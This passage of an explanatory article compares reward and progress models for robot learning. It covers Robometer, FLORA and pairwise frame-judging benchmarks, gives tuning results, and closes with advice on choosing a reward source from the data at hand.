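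The real-robot results are better. For each of four tasks on two kinds of robot, the researchers collected 60 attempts by the starting policy, scored them with the progress model, and retrained the policy on the attempts that scored well. Average success over the four tasks, with 60 trials each, rose from 34% to 65%. With scores from untuned Qwen3-VL, the average was 48%, but success rose from 8% to 95% at pulling a tissue out of its box and fell from 47% to 18% at opening a drawer. The researchers did not train a policy on the same attempts without scoring them, so some of the gain may come from the additional data. The drawer result is still a warning about using an untuned model, even a capable one, on a task that depends on contact.

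### Whether general models still need tuning

Xu and colleagues argue that general reward models still require per-task work. They say Robometer and RoboReward rely on task-specific low-rank tuning before deployment, which takes about 8 hours on one graphics card.

Both models can run without that tuning, as in the table above, but in the tests they often don't run very well. The 8 hours are machine time, which is usually cheaper than the same number of hours of labelling. FLORA also needs machine time. Its program tracks points on the gripper and the objects, then GPT-4.1 writes code that turns their positions into a progress score, and an optimiser tunes the numbers in the code. This takes 1 to 8 hours per task. The resulting reward still works with a new box or a new camera angle, but a new instruction means starting again.

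Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, give better evidence for the same objection. They showed models two images of a robot at work and asked which one was closer to success. The images were often only seconds apart, or came from a success and a failure that had started from the same position. Chance is 50%. On eight simulated kitchen tasks, the results were:

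| Model | Tuned on this robot's episodes? | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | No | 54.7% |
| GVL | No | 53.1% |
| ROVER, which splits the task into steps | No | 72.1% |
| ProgressLM, which estimates progress | Yes | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, successes only | Yes | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, successes and failures | Yes | 93.6% |

Despite their low scores, general models can detect some progress. Earlier methods got an average of 73% right when the two images were more than seven seconds apart, but only 56% when they were one to five seconds apart. A reward for trial-and-error training has to detect these smaller differences too.

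The tuning took few labels. A person or the simulator marked each episode as a success or a failure. A program then paired each frame of a success with a slightly later one, and each frame of a failure with the frame at the same moment of a success from the same starting position. About 30 starting positions per task gave some 21,000 pairs. For each real-robot task, the researchers used between 41 and 108 labelled episodes.

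Leaving out the failures lowered performance by only 5 points overall, but by about 26% on the pairs that compare a success with a failure. Sudhakar and colleagues also used the tuned model to choose among a robot's five possible next movements, based on a video model's prediction of each outcome. The robot picked up a Lego brick in 16 of 50 trials, up from 11, while the version without failures managed 12. Successes at stacking a cup on a block rose from 23 to 32. These gains are modest, and the system is slow because the video model needs about 25 seconds per decision on eight graphics cards.

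The tuned model lost little accuracy on objects it hadn't seen, getting 91.4% correct. On six new tasks it got 74.0%, well above chance but far below its result on the tasks it was tuned on. Nobody has run this test on a tuned CLIP, but it would probably not do better on details this small, because it takes one image at a time and compresses it into 512 numbers.

For now, tuning on the robot's own episodes, including some failures, still makes models much better at fine distinctions, even models far bigger than CLIP. Tuning may not be needed for judging whole recordings, where differences are large and a general model can be good enough.

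### Choosing by what is already at hand

- Someone who works only in a simulator and can read the objects' positions should write the reward in code. Captions become worthwhile if the reward later has to judge real images, and then the first thing to collect is a set of labelled real frames to test it on.
- With dozens of demonstrations of one task, imitation is the obvious start. If the policy gets stuck, the same recordings can train a reward on frame order, but only together with some failed attempts.
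- With a handful of demonstrations, it is worth trying GVL with one of them in the prompt, or a video encoder as in *RoboCLIP*. FLORA is an option if the objects are easy to track and the task won't change.
- A reliable success signal is enough by itself if the agent sometimes succeeds by accident. If it hardly ever does, a FuRL-style correction may speed things up.
- For a large pile of old recordings and many different instructions, a general robot reward model can sort the good attempts from the bad. Sixty or so hand-labelled episodes will show whether it can be trusted on a given task.
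- A few dozen labelled successes and failures from the robot's own attempts are probably the best thing to collect for any task that depends on contact.
- If there is nothing but a sentence, the largest available encoder and a hundred labelled frames to check it are a sensible first step, particularly for poses and other tasks where success fills the picture.
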